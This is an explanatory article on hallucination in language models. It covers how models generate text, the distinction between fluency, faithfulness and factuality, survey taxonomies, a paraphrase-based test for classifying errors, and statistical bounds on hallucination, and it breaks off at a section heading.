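# Hallucination in Language Models and the Trade-off Between Faithfulness and Fluency

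## How language models write, and what faithful and fluent mean

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any piece of text, which word is likely to come next. Chatbots, translation programs and automatic summarisers run on such models, and they now write smooth, grammatical prose almost without fail. Some of what they write is wrong all the same. A summary may include a figure that appears nowhere in the article, or an answer may cite a book that nobody wrote. Hallucination is the usual name for this: plausible generated content that is either false or unsupported by the material the model had to work from. (Authors disagree about where exactly the boundary runs.)

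Fluency is how naturally a generated text reads, and faithfulness is whether its source supports it. Readers notice a clumsy sentence at once, but they notice an unsupported one only if they check it against the evidence. Researchers therefore study the two qualities together, and they suspect that improving one may worsen the other.

### One token at a time

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), most English words are roughly one token each, but the twelve-word German title of an Einstein paper comes to 27.

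Suppose the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The program splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers (768 or 1,024, for example) that represents its meaning. The network processes these lists through its layers and produces a probability for each possible next token. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks one token. If it picks "all", it adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the computation on "So long and thanks for all". This time "the" gets 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The cycle stops when the program picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

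Jurafsky and Martin express each step as the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. The probability of a longer sequence is the product of these probabilities, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

A language model answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, because its training text contained many questions followed by their answers. Once "Charles" is added, "Darwin" becomes the likely next token. No step in this loop looks up the answer or checks whether it is true, though developers can add such steps, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine.

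A source, such as an article to summarise or a sentence to translate, comes first in the model's input, followed by the tokens the model has already generated. Each new token depends on both, so a wrong token influences everything after it.

Decoding is the rule that picks a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

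### Where the probabilities come from

Developers set the probabilities by training the network in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token in turn. After every miss, they adjust the network's internal numbers so that the right token would have scored higher. The resulting model writes well but is poor at following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT, OpenAI's family of models. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a fluent sentence that didn't answer the request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

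Developers address this with instruction tuning, which continues the same prediction exercise on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. They then use preference alignment, which trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people or another model have marked one response as better. This training makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so. The preferred response only has to be better than the other one, and it can still be false. In one pair that the textbook reproduces, the prompt asks whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes", and the preferred one wrongly asserts that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

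Pretraining is by far the largest of these stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives figures for a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. The main pretraining run covered 6 trillion tokens. The variant that reasons at length before answering then trained on about 2.3 million worked examples and some 200,000 preference pairs. A single example can run to thousands of tokens, but pretraining still used far more data. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), divides pretraining further, with a "midtraining" phase and an extension to longer texts before instruction tuning begins.

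### Five sentences about a clinic

Fluency is how natural, grammatical and readable a text is, and a judge of fluency does not look at the source. Faithfulness is whether the source supports what the text asserts. Factuality is whether the text is true of the world, whatever the source contains. These are three separate tests, and a small invented case shows how they come apart. Take this source:

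"The clinic opened in March 2019 with 12 beds. Dr Osei runs it."

Suppose that both sentences are true and that the clinic stands opposite the railway station, a fact the source leaves out. A model might write any of the following five things.

| Output | Fluent? | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clinic, March 2019 the opening, beds 12. Running of it: Dr Osei." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Dr Osei runs the clinic, which opened with 12 beds in March 2019." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
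| "Dr Osei runs the clinic, which opened with 20 beds in March 2019." | Yes | No: contradicts the source | No |
| "Dr Osei runs the clinic, which opened with 12 beds in March 2019 opposite the railway station." | Yes | No: the source gives no location | Yes |
| "Dr Osei runs the clinic, which opened with 12 beds in March 2019 opposite the town hall." | Yes | No: the source gives no location | No |

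The 20-bed sentence differs from the good paraphrase by a single number. Both have the same grammar and rhythm, so a judge of fluency has no reason to prefer either. The railway-station and town-hall sentences are even harder to tell apart. A careful reader with the source open can establish only that neither location is in it, and would need a map to find out which sentence is true.

A faithful output can still be wrong. If the source were mistaken and the clinic had really opened with 14 beds, the good paraphrase would be faithful but false. A model that wrote "14 beds" because the right figure appeared in its pretraining text would be unfaithful, even though the figure was correct.

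Researchers do not always use the terms this way. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. By that definition, the railway-station sentence is a hallucination even though it is true, but they grant that such additions can be useful background. They also note that some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes "factual" and "faithful" mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues keep the words apart. The distinction is useful in the clinic example because a summariser that must add nothing and a chatbot that must be right can fail on different sentences.

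### How translation supplied the terms

Machine translation researchers scored content and style separately decades before chatbots. In 1992 the American research agency ARPA had panels of professional translators grade the output of the systems it was funding, but few translators could spare a week for the job, and those who came struggled to agree. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how ordinary English speakers, who did not need to know the original language, replaced the panels. They made two kinds of judgement on a five-point scale. For adequacy, they took a professional translation cut into fragments and judged how much of each fragment's information appeared in the machine's version. For fluency, they read the machine's sentences without the professional translation and judged whether each was good English. The evaluators rescaled every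 judgement from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over the passage.

The two scores soon diverged. In the January 1994 round, a commercial system called XLT scored highest of the French-to-English systems on both, with 0.554 for fluency and 0.786 for adequacy. IBM's Candide, which relied on statistics gathered from text, was nearly as fluent, at 0.524, but conveyed considerably less of the source's meaning, scoring 0.638 for adequacy.

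Adequacy is closer to coverage, the amount of relevant content a text includes, than to faithfulness. It does not penalize extra content, so the town-hall sentence would get full marks for including every fragment of the source. "Dr Osei runs the clinic" alone would score badly, although the source supports every word of it. Later writers on translation often combine coverage and faithfulness. In *Improving Translation Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Augmenting Instructions*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) count both added and omitted content as unfaithful, and treat "unfaithfulness" and "hallucination" as synonyms.

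The older statistical systems, which pieced translations together from a stock of phrases, tended to fail visibly. Neural networks changed that. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained systems of both types on one kind of text and tested them on others. One test sentence was a film subtitle, "Schaue um dich herum", or "Look around you". A statistical system trained on medical documents produced "Schaue by dich around." Nobody would trust that. A neural system trained on software documentation produced "Switches to paused", and one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." (Fluency was not guaranteed either. The neural system trained on law came up with "Sughum gravecorn.")

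The same thing could happen in familiar kinds of text when a word was rare. Given a German sentence in which police "closed in on" a man, the statistical system left the unknown verb in German, while the neural one produced a translation in which police "stabbed him". Koehn and Knowles worried that such "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a text.

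*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) made "hallucination" a technical term for translations "completely untethered from the source material". The word already had a positive sense in computer vision, where, according to Ji and colleagues, it meant deliberately filling in plausible detail to sharpen or repair an image.

In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) defined a hallucination as a translation that is inadequate but at least partly fluent, which made hallucinations possible to count. They trained a neural and a statistical system on German and English medical text. Müller then judged 100 sentence pairs from each of five subject areas, without knowing which system had produced which translation. Outside medicine, 35% of the neural translations were hallucinations, against 4% of the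 statistical ones. The statistical system also translated poorly there, with 57% of its translations inadequate (84% for the neural system), but most of its inadequate translations were not even partly fluent. On medical text, the hallucination rates fell to 2% and 1%. Human reference translations, included as a control, also came out at 2%, so the differences on medical text are probably noise. The study used one annotator and a small sample, but the gap between 35% and 4% is too wide for that to explain.

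Müller and colleagues attribute the gap to how the neural system generates text. It is in effect a language model of English that also takes in a representation of the German sentence. Unlike a statistical system, it can produce a translation without accounting for every part of that sentence. If the German is unlike anything in training, the system can ignore it almost entirely and still produce likely English.

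The meaning of "hallucination" shifted when chatbots arrived. A person who asks a chatbot a question often supplies no document, so the answer has no source to be faithful to. Jurafsky and Martin now define hallucinating as generating text that is factually incorrect, especially by inventing people or facts. The railway-station sentence is acceptable under their definition but fails the translators' stricter standard of support. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates first has to find out which standard was used for each.

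### What better writing might cost

Writing fluently does not always make a model less faithful. In Müller and colleagues' medical results, the neural system roughly matched human translators on both fluency and adequacy when the text was like its training data. The plain paraphrase of the clinic source also reads well without losing any support. Still, the history of translation systems gives some reason to suspect a trade-off, because the newer systems wrote better English, which hid more of their failures. It is still unclear whether, and under what conditions, making a model write better makes its statements less well supported, and whether making it keep to the evidence makes it write worse or leave more out.

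However much faithfulness is lost for fluency, the loss matters most to people who cannot check the text. Martindale and Carpuat (2018) observe in *Fluency Over Adequacy* that people who cannot read the original can readily judge a translation's fluency but usually not its adequacy. They discover errors later, if at all. Among nearly 44,000 segments from a 2016 translation competition, they counted 434 that were fluent but inadequate, about 1%. Such errors were rare, but in October 2017 Israeli police mistakenly arrested a Palestinian man because of one inaccurate Facebook translation. A bilingual editor with both texts open runs much less risk from the same error. The risk also depends on how the text is used. Ji and colleagues note that an invented line in translated medicine instructions could endanger a patient's life. They also note that users accept very little invention in summaries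 but tolerate more in open-ended chat, where they also want to be entertained.

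## How surveys classify hallucinations

Researchers who count hallucinations often take their categories from literature surveys. These surveys use different categories, partly because their authors had different systems in mind. In early 2022, the typical subject was a summariser or translation program that worked from a document. Two years later, it was a chatbot that often had only a question to work from.

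### Contradictions and additions

Ji and colleagues designed their scheme for systems that turn one text into another. Their survey covers summarization, dialogue, question answering, descriptions of data tables and translation, and in most of these tasks an annotator can compare the output with a source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

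One of their examples is a news article reporting that the American regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that scientists thought a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready within the year. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one, because the article doesn't mention China.

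An annotator needs only the two texts to apply these labels, and doesn't have to know anything about vaccines or find out whether China really had begun trials. As a result, true statements can count as errors. Ji and colleagues even count it as a hallucination when a model reproduces a real person's email address from its training text, because the address was not in the source.

The scheme works poorly when there is no source document. Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for systems that answer questions in their own words. They reported that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, in which case "contradicts the source" means "false".

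### What a chatbot's answer can conflict with

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey they first posted in September 2023, argue that general-purpose models had stretched the meaning of hallucination. They sort errors by what the output conflicts with:

- Input-conflicting hallucinations depart from what the user supplied, whether that is the instruction or the material. A user writes about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the model's summary calls the friend Lucas.
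- Context-conflicting hallucinations contradict something the model wrote earlier. An answer about the head of the NBA, the American basketball league, starts with Adam Silver and later switches to Silver's predecessor, Stern.
- Fact-conflicting hallucinations contradict established knowledge, or make claims that nobody can verify against it. A model names Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona.

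Zhang and colleagues define "fact-conflicting" hallucination to include unverifiable claims, even though such claims may not conflict with any fact. They concede that some researchers would exempt certain unverifiable content, such as a model's idea for a research paper, but they include all of it because they want a standard that people can apply.

The input-conflicting category is also broader than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model answered "Eihei-ji", which the paragraphs didn't mention. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, although nothing in the input contradicted the answer. Ji and colleagues would call it extrinsic.

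Zhang and colleagues also list problems they do not count as hallucinations: ambiguous answers, incomplete answers, social bias, and refusals to answer something the model ought to know. They consider "Sorry, I don't know" a failure to inform rather than a fabrication. Chen and colleagues treat incompleteness differently, counting omissions from a translation as unfaithful.

Most of the attention goes to factual error. Zhang and colleagues devote most of their survey to it because they consider it harder to check (no single authority can settle every question) and more harmful in use. All 14 test sets in their main table measure factual error, so a model could do well on all of them and still add unsupported details to summaries.

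*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also objects that the older categories suit single-purpose systems. It divides hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts or cannot be checked against them, and faithfulness hallucinations, which diverge from the user's input or from other parts of the model's answer. The examples below come from the survey.

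| Family | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradiction, wrong entity | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. |
| Factuality | Contradiction, wrong relation | Edison invented the light bulb (he improved existing designs). |
| Factuality | Fabrication, unverifiable | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". |
| Factuality | Fabrication, overclaim | People widely recognise the Eiffel Tower as the start of green architecture. |
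| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers that it is Paris. |
| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The supplied text traces the Nile to the Great Lakes region of Africa, and the summary traces it to mountain ranges. |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The model correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8, then concludes that x = 3. |

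Instruction inconsistency is far from the original meaning of "hallucination." If a user asks for a translation and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris," the reply is true and invents nothing, but it counts as a hallucination because it doesn't follow the instruction.

These surveys define "context" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean the model's own earlier output, while Huang and colleagues use it to mean the material the user supplied and classify self-contradiction under logic. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses Zhang and colleagues' term "context-conflicting" for output that contradicts information from the user, which is close to Huang and colleagues' meaning.

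The meaning of "extrinsic" has also shifted. Huang and colleagues give the original meaning in their introduction, where extrinsic content is content that cannot be verified from the source. Their section on definitions adds "or external knowledge bases", so a true detail that is missing from the source but easy to look up is extrinsic under the first definition but not the second.

The two surveys even classify stereotypes differently. If a model describes a typical primary school teacher as a woman, Zhang and colleagues call this bias, which they treat as a separate problem from hallucination. Huang and colleagues classify a similar assumption, that a nurse is a woman when the user's text gives no gender, as context inconsistency, which is a type of hallucination.

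### Sorting errors by stage

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, classify hallucinations by the stage at which the error arises, which can be data, training or inference (the generation of text after training). They assign ten causes to these stages, from biased training text to faulty decoding. For each cause, they give the condition that triggers it and the form the error takes. Poor training data, for instance, leads to invented facts and false citations when the model has no evidence to draw on.

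This arrangement is more useful to developers, who can change the data or the training, than to annotators. Nobody can tell from a finished sentence alone which stage caused an error. A wrong street address might come from a bad web page, careless fine-tuning or chance during sampling. Lamba and colleagues also allow one error to have causes in several stages, so even a complete record of how a model was made would not always yield a single label.

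### The clinic under each scheme

None of these papers discusses the invented clinic, so the table applies their definitions and worked examples to it. The source gives the clinic 12 beds and no location. In the last row, the source's bed count is wrong.

| Output | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Lamba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either accurate paraphrase, clumsy or smooth | No hallucination | No hallucination | No hallucination | No hallucination |
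| "20 beds" | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting and fact-conflicting | Context inconsistency and factual contradiction | Hallucination, stage unknown |
| "opposite the railway station" (true) | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting, going by the Steve Jobs example | Context inconsistency, going by the nurse example | Unclear |
| "opposite the town hall" (false) | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting and fact-conflicting | Context inconsistency and factual contradiction | Hallucination, stage unknown |
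| "12 beds", copied from a mistaken source | No hallucination | Fact-conflicting | Factual contradiction | Hallucination, stage unknown |

The sentence about the railway station is the hardest to classify. Ji and colleagues count it as a hallucination whether or not it is true. Under the two chatbot schemes, it passes the factual test, so it can only be labeled a faithfulness hallucination. The definitions of that category refer to deviation or discrepancy, and only the examples show that adding information counts. An annotator who went strictly by the word "discrepancy" could reasonably decide that the sentence is not a hallucination.

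Lamba and colleagues define hallucination as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without reliable grounding. Under this definition, whether the sentence counts as a hallucination depends on whether the model recalled the station from its training text or guessed it, which a reader can't tell from the sentence alone.

The choice of standard greatly affects published hallucination rates. If a summariser adds one true but unsupported detail to every summary and makes no other mistakes, all of its summaries contain a hallucination by the source-only standard, but none do by a purely factual standard.

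The mistaken source produces the opposite split, because the copied bed count is an error only by the factual standard.

### Matching remedies to causes

Ji and colleagues divide remedies into those that change the data and those that change the model or the way it generates text, and list them by task. Zhang and colleagues group them by when a developer can apply them: during pretraining, instruction tuning, training on human preferences, or generation. They note that most studies focus on generation, which they consider cheaper and easier to control. Developers can see from this arrangement when to act, but the remedies aren't matched to the three types of error Zhang and colleagues define, so it is little help to someone whose model keeps contradicting itself.

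Huang and colleagues tie remedies to causes by grouping both under data, training and inference. Lamba and colleagues make the link most explicit, in a table that codes each of 21 techniques by the cause it addresses. Retrieval, which fetches relevant documents for the model to draw on, addresses biased and conflicting training data. Editing a model's stored facts addresses memorised errors, and checking its answers against outside sources addresses questions beyond its training. They also separate mitigation, which corrects a model after pretraining, from prevention, which mostly acts earlier.

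These pairings are neater than the evidence supports. Lamba and colleagues classify retrieval under data, but Zhang and colleagues classify it under generation because the model uses the documents at that stage. Lamba and colleagues also cite the same retrieval study to support both a mitigation technique and a prevention technique.

Some of their pairings rest on experiments that were not about hallucination. Their figure for adversarial training (training on deliberately misleading inputs) is a score for recognising images, mostly handwritten digits and small photographs, and they acknowledge that it may not fully apply to language. Their figure for adding structured knowledge during training comes from a program, not a chatbot, that learned to solve puzzles by writing code. Its success rate rose from 3.7% to 79.6%, which is encouraging.

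The surveys contradict one another on decoding. Lamba and colleagues blame methods that stick closely to the most probable token, while Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both blame the randomness of sampling. A developer would therefore make the model's choices more random to follow the first survey, but less random to follow either of the others.

### How far to trust a survey

Lamba and colleagues describe how they chose their studies, so readers can check the selection. They searched for work from 2020 to 2025 and found 157 candidates, which they narrowed to 112 by screening titles and abstracts. They then removed seven duplicates, five papers because of their language, and 58 because they could not get the full text. They read the remaining 42 in full and kept 30.

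It is worrying that 58 papers were excluded because their texts were missing, since most work in this field is free online. They were more than half of the papers that had passed the first screening, and almost twice as many as the review included. Lamba and colleagues describe their selection as focused, not exhaustive. Even so, a technique's place in their tables often depends on a single representative study, and each study used its own test set and measure, so the tables can't show which technique works best.

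Their comparison with ten earlier surveys also needs care, because they chose the 13 aspects of the subject on which it is based. They credit themselves with covering all 13 and none of the earlier surveys with covering more than six. The ten do not include Huang and colleagues' survey, which had already sorted causes into data, training and inference.

Zhang and colleagues give no such count. They chose papers with novel insights, strong results or reliable evaluations, and favoured recent ones. This is a sensible way to introduce a field, but it will lead readers to underestimate how often remedies fail, because papers with strong results were more likely to be included.

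### What 91 papers meant by the word

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers classify hallucinations in practice. They collected all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by how they defined hallucination.

| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
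|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| A confident or plausible factual error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty, including those that acknowledged the difference without acting on it. Kim and colleagues also looked at what researchers tried before turning to outside knowledge. Fifteen per cent of the papers concluded that a model needed new information or retraining, or that other fixes only partly worked. Most of these (11% of all the papers) had never tested whether rephrasing the question removed the error. Kim and colleagues examined only 31 papers for this part of the audit.

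They also sent a questionnaire to first authors of hallucination papers and got 24 responses, all before the respondents had seen the team's theory. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did.

Nineteen of the 24 respondents chose the availability of knowledge (whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has) as an important way to categorise errors. Kim and colleagues take this as independent support for their scheme. The support is partial, because no more than half of the respondents chose sensitivity to prompt wording, which is what the scheme measures. The sample is also small, and people who care about definitions may have been the most likely to reply.

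Another limitation of the audit is that it found papers by their titles, so it missed any that studied the same errors under names such as "factual consistency".

### Asking the same question again

Kim and colleagues propose that a wrong answer should count as a hallucination only if it is confident, meaning that its wording doesn't explicitly express doubt. They then divide the errors using a test that doesn't require access to a model's internals.

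The tester first puts the question in its original form. If the answer is right, there is nothing to classify. If it isn't, the tester repeats the question in many ways that add no hints. In the full version of the test there are 30 paraphrases, several alternative instructions and five decoding settings, from greedy decoding to moderately random sampling. The label depends on the whole set of answers:

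- If at least one is correct, the error is a semantic illusion. The model had the knowledge and failed to apply it.
- If all of them are wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. The knowledge is probably missing, or out of reach.
- If none is correct but at least one expresses doubt, the label is expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination.

For example, a model might name the wrong queen when asked the question about the mother of Afonso II. The mistake is a semantic illusion if the model answers "Dulce of Barcelona" to some rewording of the question, and a confabulation if it names the wrong queen every time.

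Both terms come from the study of people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Confabulation is a clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive.

Kim and colleagues ran the test on two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, with short factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had to answer from memory. When the models were instructed only to answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added one instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

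About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels, so the test takes little compute. Borderline labels are less reliable. More paraphrases can change a confabulation to an illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on missing knowledge.

The rate could also be too low. On a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not leak the answer, but a lucky guess also counts as correct, and the test gives a model many chances to guess.

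More awkwardly, the labels apply to questions rather than to the answers people read. Suppose a model first names the wrong queen with full confidence, then says "I don't know" under one of the test instructions. If no version of the prompt produces the right name, the question is labelled expressed uncertainty, even though the first answer was a confident falsehood. Conversely, if the model first says "I don't know" but at least one rewording produces the right name, the question is labelled a semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination.

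### Fourteen methods, tested again

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and asked each method's developers to run the experiments. Each method received only the original questions. Seven of them detect errors by estimating the model's uncertainty, and the table gives their average results.

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
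|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, labels with "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Flagged errors corrected, labels with "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The clearest result is that 29.5% of flagged illusions were corrected, compared with 3.9% of flagged confabulations. The methods varied by only about seven percentage points around each average, so no single good or bad method explains the gap. These percentages include only errors that a method had already flagged, so the share of all errors corrected would be lower.

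The detection results are much less reliable. With answer-only labels, the uncertainty-based methods missed confabulations and illusions about equally often. The 50.4% figure varied by more than 30 points across methods, and it covers only the few confabulations that remained when the models could abstain.

Kim and colleagues found that these detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty. Under the strict definition, these are false alarms, and a detector could get a good overall score mainly by picking out answers that already express doubt. Methods that use a model's internal activity did better on confabulations than methods that rely on expressed confidence, which makes sense because confabulations don't express doubt.

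The only methods that helped much with confabulations were the three that supplied outside knowledge, which corrected about 20% of them. Even these methods worked better on illusions, possibly because the material they supplied often didn't contain the needed fact.

The main result, that semantic illusions are easier to correct, could be circular, because they are defined as the errors that a model can get right with a little prompting. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears with methods that do no rephrasing. This answers the charge that the labels merely repeat the outcome of the test, but it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that illusions tend to occur on easier questions, where almost any disturbance has some chance of producing the right answer. Even then, developers could use the label to decide which errors are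 worth trying to correct with a simple fix.

The results come from two models far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and errors might split quite differently in a larger model with more knowledge. The questions also had short answers and came with no documents, so the experiment tested only factuality. It does not show whether unsupported additions to a summary would split in the same way.

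### Strict and broad definitions

Other recent definitions vary widely in scope. Alansari and Luqman, in *Large language models hallucination*, count any fluent output that is inaccurate or lacks outside support. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, define hallucination more narrowly as information that appears accurate but is fabricated. Read literally, their definition would exclude a common misconception that a model learned from its training text, such as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb.

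The case for a strict definition is strongest in question answering. Unlike a confident falsehood, an expression of doubt warns the reader to check. If a single error rate counts both, a model that expresses doubt scores no better than one that gives a confident false answer, and developers have no reason to prefer it. Kim and colleagues add the practical argument that researchers should try rephrasing before they build a retrieval system, since different wording may be enough to fix an error. Many researchers who favour broad categories already accept part of the case for a strict definition. Zhang and colleagues, for example, exclude "I don't know" from their count.

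Broad definitions work better when there is a source text. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's file needs to know about every statement the file does not support, including the true ones, because the doctor will assume they came from the file. Confidence is little help here because nearly every sentence in a summary sounds equally assured. The 19 papers in the audit that define hallucination as unfaithful output are concerned with whether the source supports the output, which an annotator can check by comparing the two texts. Their definition does not necessarily reflect confusion about uncertainty.

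The strict definition also has a loophole. Kim and colleagues' category of expressed uncertainty includes answers that say "I'm not sure, but maybe" and then give a guess. A developer could bring a model's hallucination rate close to zero by having it open every answer that way, without improving the claims that follow or making a wrong dose of medicine any safer to act on.

For most purposes, the choice of definition matters less than whether authors report each category separately. Kim and colleagues recommend separate figures for illusions, confabulations and expressed uncertainty. The same practice would suit summaries, with separate counts for statements that contradict the source, true additions and false additions. Readers could then add up the categories they consider hallucinations.

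## Why models produce fluent false statements

Nearly every English sentence in a model's training text shows how verbs agree with subjects and where articles go, but a private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. The model learns both by predicting tokens. Because it sees millions of examples of the grammar and only one of the date, it can write a grammatical sentence that gives the wrong date.

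In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed it at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave another title and placed it at MIT in 2007. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. The three invented titles sound right because they resemble the titles of real computer science dissertations, and the models had many of those to learn from.

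### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a training corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one of the 1,000 is picked at random, the chance that the other 999 don't mention that person's birthday is exactly 20%. The next birthday statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

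If a model imitates the corpus closely, about 20% of its birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It cannot work out those dates, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false. About a fifth of the model's birthday statements are therefore hallucinations, even though the training text contained no errors.

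*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turns this reasoning into a theorem about calibrated models. Calibration here means that if the model's statements are grouped by the probability it assigns them, those in each group appear in real text with that same probability, on average. Good predictors have this property. For example, a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes freely using the same probabilities will describe meals that never happened.

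Kalai and Vempala make the model's task as easy as they can. Every training document is true and states at most one fact, the world doesn't change, and no prompt misleads the model. They consider only arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts. (Sums don't qualify, because a model could learn the rules of arithmetic.) They also assume that false statements far outnumber true ones and, in the simplest version, that no unseen statement is likelier than any other to be true or to come up. For at least 99% of possible training sets, the result is:

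hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms allow for lucky guesses and for an unrepresentative sample.

With 1,000 birthday statements, the correction 7 ÷ √n is 0.22, which already cancels the 0.20. More data would not help, because the other correction, 300 ÷ 364, stays at 0.82. The formula is useful only where false versions vastly outnumber true ones, as with plausible citations or what strangers ate for lunch. *Innovation* (2026) adds that if unseen facts may differ in how often they come up, the correction grows with the corpus until the bound is uninformative. For birthdays, that takes only a few hundred statements.

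Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that suits birthdays better and also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. It starts with the share of training examples whose question appears only once and subtracts three terms: the model's miscalibration, a term that equals 2 ÷ 364 for birthdays, and (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. The table assumes a perfectly calibrated model and a corpus in which a fifth of the examples have a question that appears only once.

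| Birthday examples in training | Seen only once | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | None |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 18.0% |

"About a fifth, or more" is therefore a fair summary for a very large corpus, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a list of 1,000. A much stronger bound is impossible, because Kalai and Vempala describe a simple calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of one-offs. It mixes memorised facts with random unseen statements in the right proportions.

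The bound predicts which topics models should hallucinate about more often. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. They should make more errors about the minutes of town meetings, which contain many details that nobody repeats. The bound doesn't explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Published articles also appear in CVs, databases and other people's references, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala accept this limit of their theorem and suspect that the cause is limited capacity, because a network has to store article titles alongside everything else it learns.

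Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) by deliberately making models miscalibrated, concentrating probability on well-learned facts. Hallucination fell, as the theorem would suggest, although they treat the relationship as a qualitative guide rather than a precise formula.

Older models followed the same statistical rules, but their output was less misleading. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, is well calibrated word by word but mostly writes gibberish, so few of its sentences are coherent enough to be plausible falsehoods.

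### Why writing is harder than judging

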